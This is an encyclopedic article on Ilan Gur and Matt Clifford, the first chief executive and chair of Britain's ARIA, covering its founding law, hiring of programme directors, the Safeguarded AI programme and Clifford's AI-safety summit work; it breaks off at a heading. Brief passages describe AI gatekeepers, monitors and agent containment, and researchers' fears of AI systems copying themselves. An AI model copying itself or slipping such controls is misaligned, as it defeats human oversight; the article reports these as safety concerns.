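# Ilan Gur and Matt Clifford, founding chief executive and chair of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency

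## Their careers before ARIA and their appointment in 2022

Ilan Gur and Matt Clifford were the first chief executive and the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk, high-reward research. Gur, a materials scientist, had founded a US non-profit that helps researchers start companies. Clifford had co-founded a London firm that invests in people before they have a company. The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, appointed both on 19 July 2022. Gur ran the agency until early 2026. While chair, Clifford also advised two governments on AI. He resigned in September 2026 after joining the AI company Anthropic.

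### ARIA's purpose and the ARPA model

Dominic Cummings, chief aide to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, pushed for a British counterpart to the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). ARPA, which dates from 1958 and is now called DARPA (the D stands for Defense), funded the internet's forerunner, ARPANET, and a precursor of GPS. Johnson's government committed £800 million to the idea in the March 2020 Budget and announced the new agency's name on 19 February 2021. According to Science|Business' *UK unveils plan for £800 million disruptive innovation funder* (2021), the government promised that "prominent, world-leading scientists" would lead the agency and that it would tolerate failure much more than public funders normally do.

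In the ARPA model, expert managers on limited terms design and run their own research programmes. Ministers illustrated this with an invented case in the UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), the policy statement that accompanied the Bill. An industrial engineer applies with a vision for a flying personal transport device. Within weeks, ARIA pays her £50,000 to spend three months on a fuller proposal. If the proposal succeeds, ARIA hires her and gives her £20 million over five years. She commissions materials research from universities and fuel engineering from mixed groups of academics and companies, and pays consultants to study the transport market of 2050. Her office director and the chief executive must both approve each decision. She can stop a project whenever new evidence counts against it. At the end, other ARIA staff help her pass the intellectual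 property to existing companies or form new ones. The statement used the title Programme Manager for her job, which ARIA calls Programme Director.

DARPA also has a customer, the US Department of Defense, and ministers chose not to give ARIA one. In the Commons debate of 23 March 2021, Ed Miliband supported the Bill for Labour but objected to this choice. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021) records his argument that DARPA's success owed much to a clear mandate and to the defence department's power to buy what the research produced. He said £800 million would be spread too thinly without a mission, and suggested net zero for the first five years. He added that elected politicians should choose the goals of public spending, even if they left every individual grant to the agency. Amanda Solloway, the science minister, replied that other programmes already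 followed ministers' priorities and that the government had specifically set ARIA up without that constraint.

Lord Callanan, who took the Bill through the Lords, added there that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder with a budget of about £8 billion, already served the government's priorities. A second body doing the same would duplicate it, he said in speeches collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 6 Lord Callanan contributions to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. His argument addressed duplication but not Miliband's worry about dilution, and it left the choice of subjects to whoever became chief executive and the people they hired.

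### The freedoms in the Act

The Bill became law on 24 February 2022. Section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) allows but does not require ARIA to "give particular weight" to the large benefits that could come from research with a high risk of failure. Callanan defended the exact wording by arguing that the National Audit Office, which audits public bodies, would judge ARIA against its stated functions. Civil servants explained the reasoning in the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) from BEIS, the business department that then sponsored ARIA. They expected the agency to fully achieve only a small fraction of its goals, and to gain value from the rest through partly solved problems and new working relationships.

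Section 8 bars ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years after the Act's passage, and after that they need the approval of both Houses. The Act does not guarantee the agency's income. Under section 4, the Secretary of State "may" make grants to it and may attach conditions. ARIA can give grants, loans and prizes or invest in companies. The Act also exempted it from the public procurement rules so that it could buy research and equipment as a private firm would, and the government promised that an independent auditor would report on those purchases each year. Ministers can give ARIA directions on national security, but they have no specific power to direct how it allocates its money.

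ARIA's most contested freedom was its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, under which anyone may ask a public body for information it holds. Parliament left ARIA off the list of bodies that the 2000 Act covers, so no section of the ARIA Act states the exemption. Schedule 3 of the ARIA Act did add the agency by name to other laws, on matters such as data protection, equality and public records, so these apply to it as they do to other public bodies. The omission was rare. *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022), a protest by mySociety, a British charity that campaigns for open government, lists the Queen and MI5 among the few other examples.

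Ministers based their case on ARIA's small size. Callanan said it would employ people "in the tens", who should not spend their days on freedom of information requests. George Freeman, the science minister by January 2022, told MPs that many of the requests would be spurious (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill Debate*, 2022). Callanan called the Freedom of Information Act 2000 "a truly malign piece of legislation", though he presented that as his personal view. He said ARIA would still be scrutinised by the National Audit Office and select committees, and through an annual report and accounts laid before Parliament. He added that people could still ask universities and government departments about their own dealings with ARIA.

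The Campaign for Freedom of Information had argued as early as February 2021 that freedom of information law already protected research and commercial secrets, in a statement reprinted in Statewatch's *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law*. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also wanted the law to apply to ARIA, as a peer noted in the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*. The dispute in the Lords was mainly about how many requests ARIA would receive. DARPA, which is subject to the equivalent US law, receives about 47 a year. Callanan answered that Americans may have to pay a fee, which puts people off. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, replied that in practice only commercial requesters pay, in a speech quoted in the News Media Association's *Peers Warn Excluding ARIA From FOI Will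 Damage Public Trust*. He added that Britain's own research councils, which are subject to the British law, had each received about as many requests as DARPA. Asked why ARIA should expect so many more, Callanan said that it was a fairly new and exciting agency doing new things.

On this evidence, the critics had the stronger argument about workload. The division list in UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021) shows that they lost the vote by 134 to 126 on 14 December 2021. The government had described its decision as "evidence-informed", but the department refused a request to see the evidence. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner ruled that the department had no right to withhold it, citing ARIA's large budget and the "unusual policy decision" at issue, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022), a bulletin by data protection barristers.

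### Gur: from batteries to Activate

Gur earned all three of his degrees, including a doctorate, in materials science and engineering at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Ilan Gur*, a profile by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, his doctoral research produced a new class of cheap solar cells made from printed semiconductors, and the company Solexant took up the patents. He then co-founded Seeo, a lithium battery company that the German engineering group Bosch later acquired. He also taught courses on solar power, batteries and technology entrepreneurship at Berkeley's business school.

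From Seeo, Gur went to ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of the ARPA model. He advised on commercialising energy technologies and served in the first group of Programme Directors, the role around which the British government later designed ARIA. In 2014 he founded Cyclotron Road, a division of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ilan Gur*. The fellowship he developed there became the model for Activate, the non-profit he led until ARIA hired him.

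Activate fellowships are for scientists and engineers whose research might become a product. Each fellow joins one of Activate's communities, which in 2022 were in Berkeley, Boston and New York, with a fourth called Activate Anywhere. For two years Activate provides funding, teaches the fellow what a founder needs to know, and makes introductions to investors and partners. By the end the fellow should be running a company built on the research. Unlike an ordinary grant, which pays for a defined piece of work, Gur's fellowship pays for a person's time to turn research into a business. The Department of Energy supported the original site as one of four "Lab-Embedded Entrepreneurship Programs".

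According to Activate (2022), it had supported 142 fellows by the time Gur left, and they had started more than 100 companies. Those companies had created over 700 jobs and raised nearly $1 billion, an average of somewhat under $10 million each. Activate planned to take on 100 fellows a year within five years. These self-reported figures give little indication of how many of the technologies, in fields such as energy storage, carbon capture and geothermal power, had reached customers when Gur left.

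### Clifford: people before ideas

Clifford read history at Clare College, Cambridge, and then took a master's degree in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he says he became "an applied statistician". After that he worked for the consultancy McKinsey. He told his old college in Clare News' *Investing in talent* that the work taught him a lot but felt several stages away from the action, and he began to wonder what would happen if Britain's most ambitious graduates built things instead of becoming bankers, lawyers and consultants.

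In 2011 Clifford and Alice Bentinck started Entrepreneurs First (EF), then called Entrepreneur First. They later wrote a book together on how to be a founder. In 2013 he co-founded Code First Girls, a social enterprise that teaches women technology skills, according to New Books Network's *Matt Clifford, Founder of Entrepreneur First*. From 2018 to 2022 he wrote a weekly newsletter, "Thoughts in Between", on AI, geopolitics and metascience, the study of how science works. In 2020 he joined the board of Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds business innovation.

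EF recruits individuals, while most start-up investors wait for a team with an idea. Around 2022, more than half of its 120 staff worked on finding these people, and it brought together groups of 50 to 100 of them twice a year in five cities, many straight out of university. EF paid them for three months while they looked for a co-founder in the group and tested an idea on possible customers. In return, it got the option to invest in any company they formed.

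EF has no business to assess at the start, so it looks for what Clifford calls "edge", something in a person's skills, work or even hobbies that could plausibly support a large company six months later. This might be a deep understanding of machine learning, or years in an industry with a problem that outsiders have not noticed. Clifford explained this in *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, an interview with McKinsey, his former employer. He added that EF had "messed up" whenever it tried to predict the future itself instead of finding people who could.

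*Technology entrepreneurship and the disruption of ambition* (Clifford, 2017) contains his fullest argument for the method, which is historical. In each age, he wrote, some skill lets ambitious people act on the largest scale, and he called such skills "technologies of ambition". His examples were literacy for Cardinal Wolsey, who rose from obscurity to the top of Tudor England, military command for Napoleon, and finance for J.P. Morgan. Clifford thought that founding technology companies would come next, because software reaches billions of people, applies to almost any industry and costs so little to start with that a person who can write code no longer needs a rich backer's permission to begin.

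The second half of the essay is about how institutions open paths that once depended on birth or luck. Cathedral schools and universities spread literacy beyond the monasteries, military academies trained officers, and business schools trained managers. Clifford argued that start-up accelerators, short programmes that coach young companies, do not yet open such a path for founders because they admit only people who already have a team and an idea. This shuts out "perhaps a majority" of those who could succeed, he wrote.

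He offered no figure for that majority and conceded in a footnote that his historical cases were illustrations. EF's results partly support him. By 2022 it valued the companies it had helped to build at more than $10 billion, which shows that strangers matched on a short programme can found valuable firms, despite the Silicon Valley rule never to start a company with a stranger. EF also makes the stronger claim that these companies would not otherwise exist, but their value cannot prove this, since some of the founders might have found partners anyway.

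### The appointment

Gur was not the government's first choice as chief executive. In February 2022 Kwarteng named Peter Highnam, a British-born computer scientist who was deputy director of DARPA and had led it for a time. Times Higher Education's *Aria’s first chief executive resigns before starting job* (2022) quoted Kwarteng as calling the recruitment "a major triumph for the UK". Chemistry World's *Aria’s first chief executive withdraws before starting role* reported that Highnam pulled out six weeks after his appointment, citing personal reasons. The agency had been due to begin work in May.

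Kwarteng announced the replacement and the new chair together in July, after what he described to Parliament as a fair and open competition. Kwarteng's written statement, in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Debate*, said that Gur would serve an initial two years and Clifford four, both from 15 August. In the UK government's *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, Gur said that ARIA could deliver a better future for the world as well as for Britain, and Clifford said that it could create a new model for speeding up breakthroughs. In Activate's announcement, Gur called ARIA a chance to show at scale "the power of supporting scientists on a mission".

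Jack Grove wrote in Times Higher Education's *Aria’s CEO and chair to be tech start-up investors* (2022) that the choice of two people from start-ups might "raise questions about the direction" of the agency. Cummings had conceived of ARIA as a funder of risky, early-stage research, and in March 2021 he had told MPs that he would prefer researchers to run it, naming two US-based scientists and an Oxford mathematician. The government was meanwhile already raising Innovate UK's budget for turning research into products. Grove quoted no scientist who opposed the appointments, and the headline's "investors" described Clifford much better than Gur, who had a doctorate in science and had run research programmes at ARPA-E. Still, both men were known for producing companies, and the February 2021 promise had been of prominent scientists.

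The recorded reactions to the appointments were warm. Ottoline Leyser, a plant biologist and the head of UKRI, said she was excited about the pair and looked forward to working with them. Cummings called the news "fantastic" in a tweet quoted in Research Professional News' *Ilan Gur appointed CEO of £800 million R&D funding agency*, which also reported that Highnam's departure had been described as a "serious blow".

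### Who would do what

Gur's job was to set the agency's agenda, direct its first funding and hire the Programme Directors. He would also be its accounting officer, the person who answers to Parliament for its spending. Clifford's job was to support Gur and oversee the agency's governance. The government had described the chair's role more sternly in its 2021 policy statement, saying it wanted someone with significant board experience who could stay objective, scrutinise the executives and hold them to account on its behalf. Clifford told Clare News that ARIA depended on a political bargain that gave it a decade to prove itself, and that he also saw it as his role to make sure the bargain held across parties and changes of government.

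The Secretary of State chose the first chief executive, but the Act gives the chair the power to appoint every later one. The chair must first consult the other non-executive members, and ministers can refuse consent only on grounds of national security. A chief executive may serve at most two terms of up to five years each. The Act also allows ministers to make rules on board members' conflicts of interest. Callanan had described this to the Lords as a reserve power, for use if necessary.

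Ilan Gur and Matt Clifford took up their posts in August 2022, before ARIA legally existed. The section of the Act that establishes the agency came into force on 25 January 2023, according to the annotated text (UK Parliament, 2022).

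## Gur's years as chief executive: hiring Programme Directors and defining the mission

ARIA had no research agenda when it opened in January 2023. Gur intended the Programme Directors to set one, so he advertised the job worldwide before the agency had chosen any fields. In *Stay bold, ARIA*, his farewell note to the agency, he called this a bet that exceptional people would find bigger opportunities "than any strategic analysis could yield".

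### Choosing the directors

The first question on the application form was what applicants would do if they could direct up to £50 million towards one bold scientific or technical advance. Nearly 400 people applied in the first round. According to ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023), the selectors spent more than 80 hours reading applications and 66 hours interviewing, then brought the finalists together for a day. The agency announced eight Programme Directors on 11 September 2023.

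Gemma Bale and Sarah Bohndiek, who both build medical imaging devices at Cambridge, joined as co-directors of one programme. Angie Burnett, a plant biologist, also came from Cambridge. Jacques Carolan was a physicist and neuroscientist at University College London, Jenny Read was a professor of vision science at Newcastle, and Mark Symes was a professor of electrochemistry at Glasgow. Suraj Bramhavar had co-founded a cloud computing start-up. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", was an AI safety researcher at Oxford who had worked as a software engineer at Twitter.

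Gur thought the first Programme Directors brilliant but academic. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that three-quarters of them had mainly university careers (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025), so for the second round he looked for people from industry and start-ups. ARIA held recruiting events in the summer of 2024 across the UK and in cities such as Boston, San Francisco, Copenhagen and Geneva. Applications opened that September, and more than 300 people applied within a few weeks.

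ARIA's *How we found our new Programme Directors* (2025) describes how applicants were selected. The form again asked about the £50 million, and also about something the applicant had built from scratch. The selectors looked for independence of thought, adaptability and conviction, and added a criterion, "value perception", meaning the ability to connect a technical idea to a use. Senior staff held the first interviews, asking candidates for a scientific idea they believed but that might sound irrational, and for a version of their vision they would be embarrassed to say out loud. Outside experts then joined a technical interview designed around each candidate's field. At the finalist day, candidates gave short talks and did group exercises, and the selectors watched how they took up and challenged each other's ideas.

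ARIA announced eight more directors on 7 April 2025. The virologist Nathan Wolfe came from Stanford, the materials scientist Ivan Jayapurna from the University of California, and Claire Donoghue from the drug company AstraZeneca. Yannick Wurm was a professor of evolutionary genomics in London who had built start-ups. Alex Obadia had co-founded a blockchain research company, and Rico Chandra was a physicist who had developed radiation detectors. The other two were Brian Wang and Nicole Wheeler.

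Clifford does not appear in ARIA's accounts of either search. He told MPs that he had worried most that eight directors might produce only four programmes, and that he had been "completely wrong".

A third call for Programme Directors closed on 28 September 2026. Kathleen Fisher, who had by then succeeded Gur as chief executive, set out the timetable in *Become an ARIA programme director*: online interviews in October and November, a finalist day on 10 December and a start in May 2027.

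### What a director can do

Programme Directors serve for three to five years. Gur explained this limit to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2024. He said that directors who know they will leave have no reason to make decisions to advance their careers at ARIA or please their boss, and that new directors can discard outdated assumptions.

Before designing a programme, a new director defines an "opportunity space", a broad, very important area that few people are exploring. Gur told the second group, who had arrived with strong ideas, to come up with at least one alternative before pursuing them. Several directors ended up working far from their own fields. Bale and Bohndiek, the medical imaging specialists, chose to forecast climate tipping points, and Read moved from vision science to robot hardware.

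The director next publishes a thesis, a short document arguing for a specific goal, and asks researchers and the public to criticise it. ARIA then reviews the programme internally, checking whether success could be transformative, whether the work is different from what others already fund, whether the goal is clear enough for researchers to apply, and whether the design deals responsibly with regulation and ethics. If the programme passes, the director invites proposals, takes advice from outside reviewers and chooses a set of projects. ARIA pays the full project costs, so universities do not have to find matching money.

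Directors can overrule their reviewers. Gur described panels in which the director preferred a junior researcher whose idea fitted the thesis better, and a reviewer could not believe that ARIA would turn down the best-known scientist in the field. Directors can also stop projects. They review each one every quarter and mark it red, amber or green. Bramhavar decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them.

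Programme Directors do not have the final say on funding, and Gur approved every major funding decision himself. The board stayed out of individual programmes. Clifford told the Lords that its job was to set principles, oversee the executives and protect the agency's willingness to take risks. Gur also refused to give outside committees a veto, because he thought they would settle on the safest option. Symes's programme on cooling the climate, which includes research into deliberate intervention and drew angry public responses, has an oversight committee of international experts. Its members see all the project information and may voice concerns publicly at any time, but they cannot stop a project. Gur published the programme's proposals and contracts in response to the protests, and told MPs that ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law did not give it a mandate to work in secret.

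In September 2025, when the first Programme Directors had been in post for about two years, Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, asked what would prevent a director from leaving to join an organisation that he or she had funded. Gur answered that directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but that the rules for departing directors were still in draft.

### Safeguarded AI, from hiring to research

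Dalrymple's programme is an example of this, and of how quickly a thesis can become outdated. He had spent years working on how mathematics could guarantee that an AI system is safe. His original thesis, published in early 2024, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would stand between a powerful AI system and the world. ARIA said the programme would aim for numerical safety guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

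The method relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. For an AI system to balance an electricity grid, for example, experts first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The AI system then proposes a way of running the grid and supplies a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that the limit holds. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but a small, trusted program can check it with little computation.

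Such a proof covers only the model and the specification. If the model describes the grid wrongly, or the experts forgot a danger, the proof can be valid and the grid still unsafe. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann accepts that trust ultimately depends on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people audit them, and monitors that raise an alarm when the real system departs from the model.

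ARIA committed £59 million to the programme over four years and opened with a £3.5 million call for work on the underlying mathematical language (ARIA, 2024). Two other parts of the programme would train AI systems to use the tools and try them out in industry. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca began a project on letting AI control the manufacture of medicines. Companies cannot yet automate this because they do not understand well enough how the controls would affect the drug.

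In late 2025 ARIA dropped the plan to train specialised AI systems, because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work into the tools. It later cancelled a second round of industrial projects but let the existing ones finish. The original plan was based on the assumption that developers might keep dangerous models off the open market, which would have left room for a safer, verified way of using them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that this assumption had proved false.

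Ammann also gives a political reason. Under the first thesis, the programme sought to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, but she judged that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security. Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning, replaced Dalrymple as Programme Director in the first half of 2026, and he became its Technical Advisor.

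By December 2026 the programme was divided into tools and their applications. ARIA was putting £22 million into eight security projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. They will test whether AI can help prove that software in everyday use is secure. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its changes of direction are a fair example of the flexibility Gur promised Parliament, but they also removed the 2024 thesis's most distinctive aim, a global standard for releasing powerful AI.

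Under Gur, ARIA started other work on AI. Bramhavar's programme seeks AI hardware that costs a thousandth as much to run as today's. Obadia worked on how AI agents acting for different people could trust each other, and Donoghue worked on combining AI with new sensors to improve medical diagnosis. With ARIA's support, Pillar VC (2025), an American investment firm, opened a fellowship that places AI specialists in British science laboratories for a year. In autumn 2025, ARIA invited applications from teams with "AI scientists", systems that can form a hypothesis, test it and write up the result. ARIA's *AI Scientist* reports that the agency received 245 applications and doubled the funding to £6 million, for 12 projects.

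### Gur on ARIA's mission

Gur summed up his approach to the Lords as "we back people and then projects". He said governments usually either pick a problem and look for research that could solve it, or give good scientists freedom and wait to see what emerges. He wanted ARIA to find what both methods miss, which he argued takes people who see a field differently. His example was Carolan, a quantum physicist by training, who noticed that many brain disorders arise in circuits spanning several regions of the brain. Treating those circuits would need surgeons, engineers and neuroscientists who seldom meet. Eric Gilliam, who interviewed Gur for *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions*, wrote that the founding team regarded the agency itself as an experiment in how to fund science.

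As a rough test of a good programme, Gur hoped that if he polled experts, half would call it brilliant and half a waste of money. If all of them admired it, someone else would probably do it anyway, and if all of them dismissed it, it was probably a bad idea.

Gur and Clifford expected most programmes to miss their goals. Clifford told the Lords that he would be comfortable if all but one of the early programmes failed, provided that each was ambitious enough that its success alone would justify ARIA's existence. This reasoning comes from venture capital and depends on running enough programmes. Lord Wei, a venture investor, asked about projects with a 5% chance of success. If every programme had that chance, independently of the others, seven programmes would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one success, and 20 would have about a 64% chance. Gur told MPs that ARIA probably needed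 at least a dozen opportunity spaces, and perhaps 20, in its first decade. He also admitted that his predictions for any one programme were highly uncertain.

Success is harder to judge at ARIA than in venture capital, because ARIA takes no shares in what it funds and so has no investment returns to count. Gur said that a successful programme would have "changed the conversation globally" about what is possible or valuable in a field, and that missing a target could still be progress if people learned from it. Baroness Brown, who chaired the Lords committee, asked whether he would keep funding projects that plainly could not reach their targets. He said no. If one of Bramhavar's projects could achieve a hundredfold improvement but not a thousandfold one, ARIA would ask whether the smaller gain could still change what industry invests in. If it could not, ARIA would probably end or redirect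 the project.

That answer gives a director a usable rule for a single project, but Parliament cannot use it to judge the whole agency, because almost any lively programme can claim to have changed a conversation. Gur's early indicators are more concrete: new technical capabilities, researchers moving into a field, and investment. By September 2025 he could point to about seven new start-ups and to seven foreign organisations that had set up British subsidiaries. These are signs of activity, but they do not yet amount to the transformation he promised.

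Allison Gardner, a Labour MP and scientist, doubted that programmes of three to five years differed much from the short grants that frustrate researchers elsewhere. She said new equipment alone can take three years to get working. Gur replied that a programme was a first step and that a second or third might follow. Clifford added that if nobody else wanted to pay after three to five years, that would itself be a failure. This approach discourages dependence on ARIA, but it leaves slow experiments of the kind Gardner described without a sure source of money.

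### Gur on AI

Gur said much less about AI than about people and institutions. At the launch of Safeguarded AI, he said that AI might be the defining technology of the century, but that society would benefit only if it could verify and rely on what AI systems produce. He presented safety to MPs mainly as a condition for adoption. He argued that a factory will not hand control to AI without guarantees, so better guarantees would let more industries use it.

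Gur told the same committee that ARIA had "not yet addressed or solved" the use of AI as a tool of science. The agency could not have built its working methods around AI when it began, he said, but now had a chance to lead in using AI to direct research as well as carry it out. He described how Wheeler had rehearsed a workshop with 20 or 30 AI agents, each standing in for an expert in some field, to find the weak points in her idea before meeting real scientists. The agency's fuller statements on AI scientists came from Antony Rowstron, who joined from Microsoft as chief technology officer in June 2025. Clifford answered most of the policy questions. When MPs turned to AI and copyright, Gur said he had nothing to add, but wondered whether ARIA could invent a way to track what models train on.

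### Money and pay

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons committee, raised a report that ARIA had spent only £16.5 million on research in two years. Gur said this was exactly what he had expected, because the agency had to be set up, the directors had to devise their programmes, and the money then goes out over three to five years. He put total commitments at roughly £450 million. Clifford was less satisfied with the pace. He thought the biggest single delay was probably the wait for a chief financial officer, because ARIA could not legally come into being without one and the person they wanted had a very long notice period.

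The gap between commitments and payments explains most of the low figure, and the government still increased ARIA's funding. In the June 2025 spending review, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised ARIA at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, an average of at least £250 million a year, compared with £160 million a year in the original five-year budget. ARIA also has unusual freedom in how it spends. The Treasury approved a single business case for the whole agency, and Clifford confirmed to Malthouse that officials do not examine each programme when ARIA draws its money.

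Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) put Gur's pay package for 2024-25 at £455,000, including a salary of £380,000 to £385,000, a bonus of £47,500 and pension contributions. The prime minister's salary was £172,153. In a statement in the article, ARIA praised the foundations Gur had laid and his successor's record but did not defend his pay.

MPs also objected to where the research money went. More than half went to London and the south-east, and the West Midlands received 0.8%. Gur said the best-known southern institutions had been quicker to apply, and that directors were now touring the regions to find researchers. He also said ARIA should look into the West Midlands figure. A year later Fisher conceded to peers that "we are not where we want to be".

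### The dispute over American partners

Lord Drayson, a former science minister, pressed ARIA for two years on whether Britain would keep the benefits of the research it funded. In 2024 he asked who would own the results of work ARIA was funding at Cornell University in New York. Gur said Cornell would, since ARIA leaves intellectual property with the institutions it funds. If they license it to a company outside the UK, Britain receives an extra royalty.

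Clifford defended the principle behind this, saying that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to the people who use the technology, so Britain gains mainly by adopting it. Drayson was not convinced. Clifford's argument is a good reason for a government to fund research without owning shares in it. It is a weaker reply to concerns about British growth, because patients and firms abroad can adopt a new treatment just as easily, and the jobs and taxes from making it go to the country where the company is based.

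The argument resumed on 8 September 2026, when Fisher appeared before the Lords committee. This time Drayson criticised the "activation partners", the investors and other organisations that ARIA pays to help turn its research into companies. Gur had started the scheme, and most of the partners were based in the US. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports Drayson's fear that they would become "acquisition partners", helping to move the best of ARIA's inventions into foreign ownership.

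Fisher replied that the American investors had to set up British operations and invest all the money in the UK. She did not see a huge risk, and thought it mattered more that a young company survived than where its money came from. She added that keeping such companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility". The condition she described secures early investment for Britain, but it would not stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a company once it had grown, which was Drayson's concern.

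## Clifford's work on AI policy for two governments, 2023 to 2025

While Gur was choosing ARIA's first Programme Directors in 2023, Clifford was helping Rishi Sunak's Conservative government create another new public body, the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to his website, he led the design work. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and later the AI Security Institute.

### A public body to test AI models

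The Taskforce started with £100 million to find out what the most advanced AI models could do and whether any of it was dangerous. Governments had left this work to the developers. Clifford gave MPs his reasons for changing this in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly by testing GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, but he said private companies do not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. OpenAI had also had no serious competitor at the time, and he expected commercial pressure to shorten the testing of its next model.

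Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Taskforce and hired researchers from universities and industry. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board. In the summer of 2023, three leading developers agreed to let the Taskforce test their models. The testers used each model in the form the public would get and did not ask for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They insisted that the developers not log their queries, so that their questions about weapons could not be used to train a later model.

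Clifford compared the new institute with ARIA in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. He thought both had attracted talented people because a narrow mission and few bureaucratic obstacles let them see the effect of their work. He admitted that he had been "playing on easy mode", with new organisations, money and a prime minister who wanted results. He was less sure that anyone could reform the pension system in this way.

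### The Bletchley Park summit

On 10 August 2023 the UK government appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black as Sunak's representatives for an international summit on AI safety. Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had prepared G7 and G20 meetings for Britain. Clifford took leave from EF, and the government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* stated that his summit work would be separate from his role as chair of ARIA. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's briefing from the same day, reported that ministers had yet to settle the date, the guests, the intended result, and whether China could take part. The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November.

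Some in Sunak's own party disliked the decision to invite China. Clifford told ChinaTalk that an international conversation about governing AI would not have been credible without China. He went to Beijing and found people there much more willing to talk than he had expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI described almost the same dangers that worried Western researchers, including AI systems copying themselves and helping people make biological or nuclear weapons.

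Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. On the second day, Sunak discussed model testing with allied governments and the companies, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a separate session for ministers from all 28 countries. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, later asked whether China had refused to join the testing agreement. Clifford answered that the organisers had never planned to include China, because the tests touched on national security and Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's customers. Bell pointed out that this commercial separation could change.

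In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misused them or lost control of them. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop domestic policies in proportion to them, support an international research network, and meet again in 2024. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

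Clifford had expected little more from an agreement that included China. He described the global part of the summit as "thin" and the co-operation among Western countries as "thick". But he thought the timing had mattered, because in late 2023 China felt behind in AI and American controls on chip exports seemed to be working. Chinese confidence recovered within months, and he doubted that the same text would have been possible by May 2024. Ministers from all 28 countries also commissioned a "State of the Science" report, chaired by Bengio, for the next summit in South Korea.

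Clifford called the agreement on testing a landmark. He said nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement issued after the session, is more weakly worded. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and the governments accepted a growing role in outside evaluation, but the statement does not commit any company to hand over a model. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access to their models. Clifford said they had agreed to the access needed to test for extreme risks before release, but that the agreement was not binding and in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". In practice, access depended on the contracts the institute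 was negotiating with each developer.

### Whose risks, and whose summit?

Butler also suggested to Emran Mian, the senior official giving evidence beside Clifford, that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that civil society groups had taken part and that some of the reporting was overdone. Critics thought the summit gave too much attention to AI companies and remote catastrophes, and too little to present harms such as biased decisions about jobs or housing. Some called it regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Nick Clegg of Meta thought fears about AI were excessive and compared them to past moral panics about video games, radio and the bicycle, Fortune (2023) reported.

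Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He said that in a session on bias, the institute's researchers had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice to people whose words suggested they were working class. He responded to the charge of capture by saying that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". He thought small firms would gain because they could build on a model that someone else had already checked.

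That is a fair defence of testing the largest developers first, though the scrutiny was voluntary. It did not satisfy Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the committee, who asked who would deal with AI already in use. Mian said regulators appeared to have the powers they needed, but he could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes. Clifford argued that AI mostly makes familiar problems bigger, so regulators needed people and skills more than new laws. Clark said this was "worth checking" rather than assuming, and his argument was stronger because Mian had no assessment to show him.

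### Clifford on the dangers of AI

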